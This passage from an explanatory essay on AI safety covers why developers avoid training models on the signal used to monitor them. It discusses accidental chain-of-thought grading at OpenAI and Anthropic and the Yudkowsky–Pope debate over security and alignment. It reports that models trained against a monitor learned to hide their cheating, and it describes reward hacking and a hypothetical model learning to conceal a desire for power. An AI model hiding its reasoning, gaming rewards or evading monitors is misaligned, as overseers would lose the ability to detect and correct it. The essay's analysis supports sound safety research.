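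In both studies, an explanation changed what the model learned. When the users in Betley's training examples said they needed insecure code for a computer security class, the model did not give the malicious answers. Anthropic largely prevented the wider misbehaviour by telling its model during training that cheating was acceptable there. These cases fit the original meaning of goal misgeneralisation only loosely, because the training examples or rewards were faulty. But as in CoinRun, the model could have learned several lessons from the same behaviour in training, and the researchers had to rule out the harmful one.

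### A rule about the checking signal

The 2025 study of hidden cheating suggests that developers should not train a model on the signal they use to check it. As worded, this design principle is not limited to one kind of model. It resembles the older machine-learning rule that developers should keep test questions out of the training data.

OpenAI adopted a version of it in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company said that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. It also said that developers should avoid rewarding successful hacks and should keep agents' records in storage that prevents later changes. Such storage would support compromise recording, one of the two rules that Saltzer and Schroeder doubted would suit computers.

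OpenAI had a policy against grading the chain of thought but broke it by accident, and discovered its errors only after building a system to search for them. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside assessment by Redwood Research, reports that the affected grader handled 1.5 per cent of attempts in part of the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8 per cent of reinforcement-learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

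The company found no clear sign that its models' reasoning had become harder to monitor. The reviewer mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the mistake had caused. But the tests might have missed a rare effect. Suppose a model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1 per cent of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only then. Since 1.5 per cent of attempts were affected, that would be 15 attempts in a million (the review says 150, apparently in error). Training on a very large scale could still teach the model to stop mentioning that desire, while its average scores stayed the same.

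Keeping graders away from the reasoning may not be enough. Redwood Research points out that training on a model's answers can also change its reasoning, and that new models may inherit behaviors from older models whose outputs they are trained on. Developers also put some optimization pressure on a monitor when they use it to choose between finished models. By analogy with best-of-*n* sampling, choosing the best of ten models gives a *d* of only about 1.2, so occasional checks should degrade the monitor's signal far less than rewarding models on it throughout training.

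A leading developer supports the rule, but two companies have broken it by accident. The best evidence for it is an experiment, because nobody has traced a serious failure in a released model to a violation of the rule.

### How far alignment resembles security

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) that alignment needs the habits of good security engineers. An ordinarily cautious engineer thinks of attacks and blocks each one, for example by guarding a password file more closely. An engineer with a security mindset tries to rely on fewer assumptions, and scrambles the stored passwords in case someone steals the file anyway. Yudkowsky argued that a powerful AI system searching for ways to reach its goal will find flaws its designers did not imagine, much as an attacker would.

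Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, rejected the comparison between computer security and alignment in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He argued that a small mistake can defeat an entire security system, but neural networks often tolerate crude changes and may still work after researchers swap some of their layers or average the weights of two related models. Security engineers also face an intelligent opponent from the start, whereas in alignment the main potential opponent is the AI system itself, and it never becomes one if developers train it successfully.

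The evidence from reward hacking supports parts of both arguments. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true reward rose and fell smoothly, and moderate optimisation against an imperfect reward was useful. This is closer to Pope's view than to the view that one flaw defeats the whole system. Betley's result also depended on the explanations given in the training examples, which computer security gave no reason to expect. But training against the monitor was enough for models to find its weakness and learn to hide their cheating, without help from a human attacker.

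The disagreement is therefore largely about how strongly training pushes against a safeguard and whether a rare failure matters. Pope's examples concern how well models work in typical conditions. A monitor that misses only one case in a thousand also works well in typical conditions, but training may make the cases it misses common.

Christodorescu and colleagues want to apply security methods to AI agents, but they point out that proofs of security start from a precise assumption. A proof may assume that nobody can factor very large numbers quickly, as in cryptography, or that attackers cannot alter an operating system's trusted computing base. It is unclear what the assumption could be for agents, because a model that helps enforce the rules behaves unpredictably and may evade them through reward hacking.

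*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes enforcing limits outside the model, so that security does not depend on assumptions about the model's behaviour. The limits apply whether an unwanted action comes from an attacker, a mistake or a wrong goal. The paper does not try to remove deceptive behaviour from the model, and it leaves open how to verify that the limits match what the user meant. Christodorescu and colleagues also ask which principles would suit a language model. Depending on the purpose, developers might treat it as a program, as a person who makes mistakes, or as an adviser that can recognise a security risk before acting.
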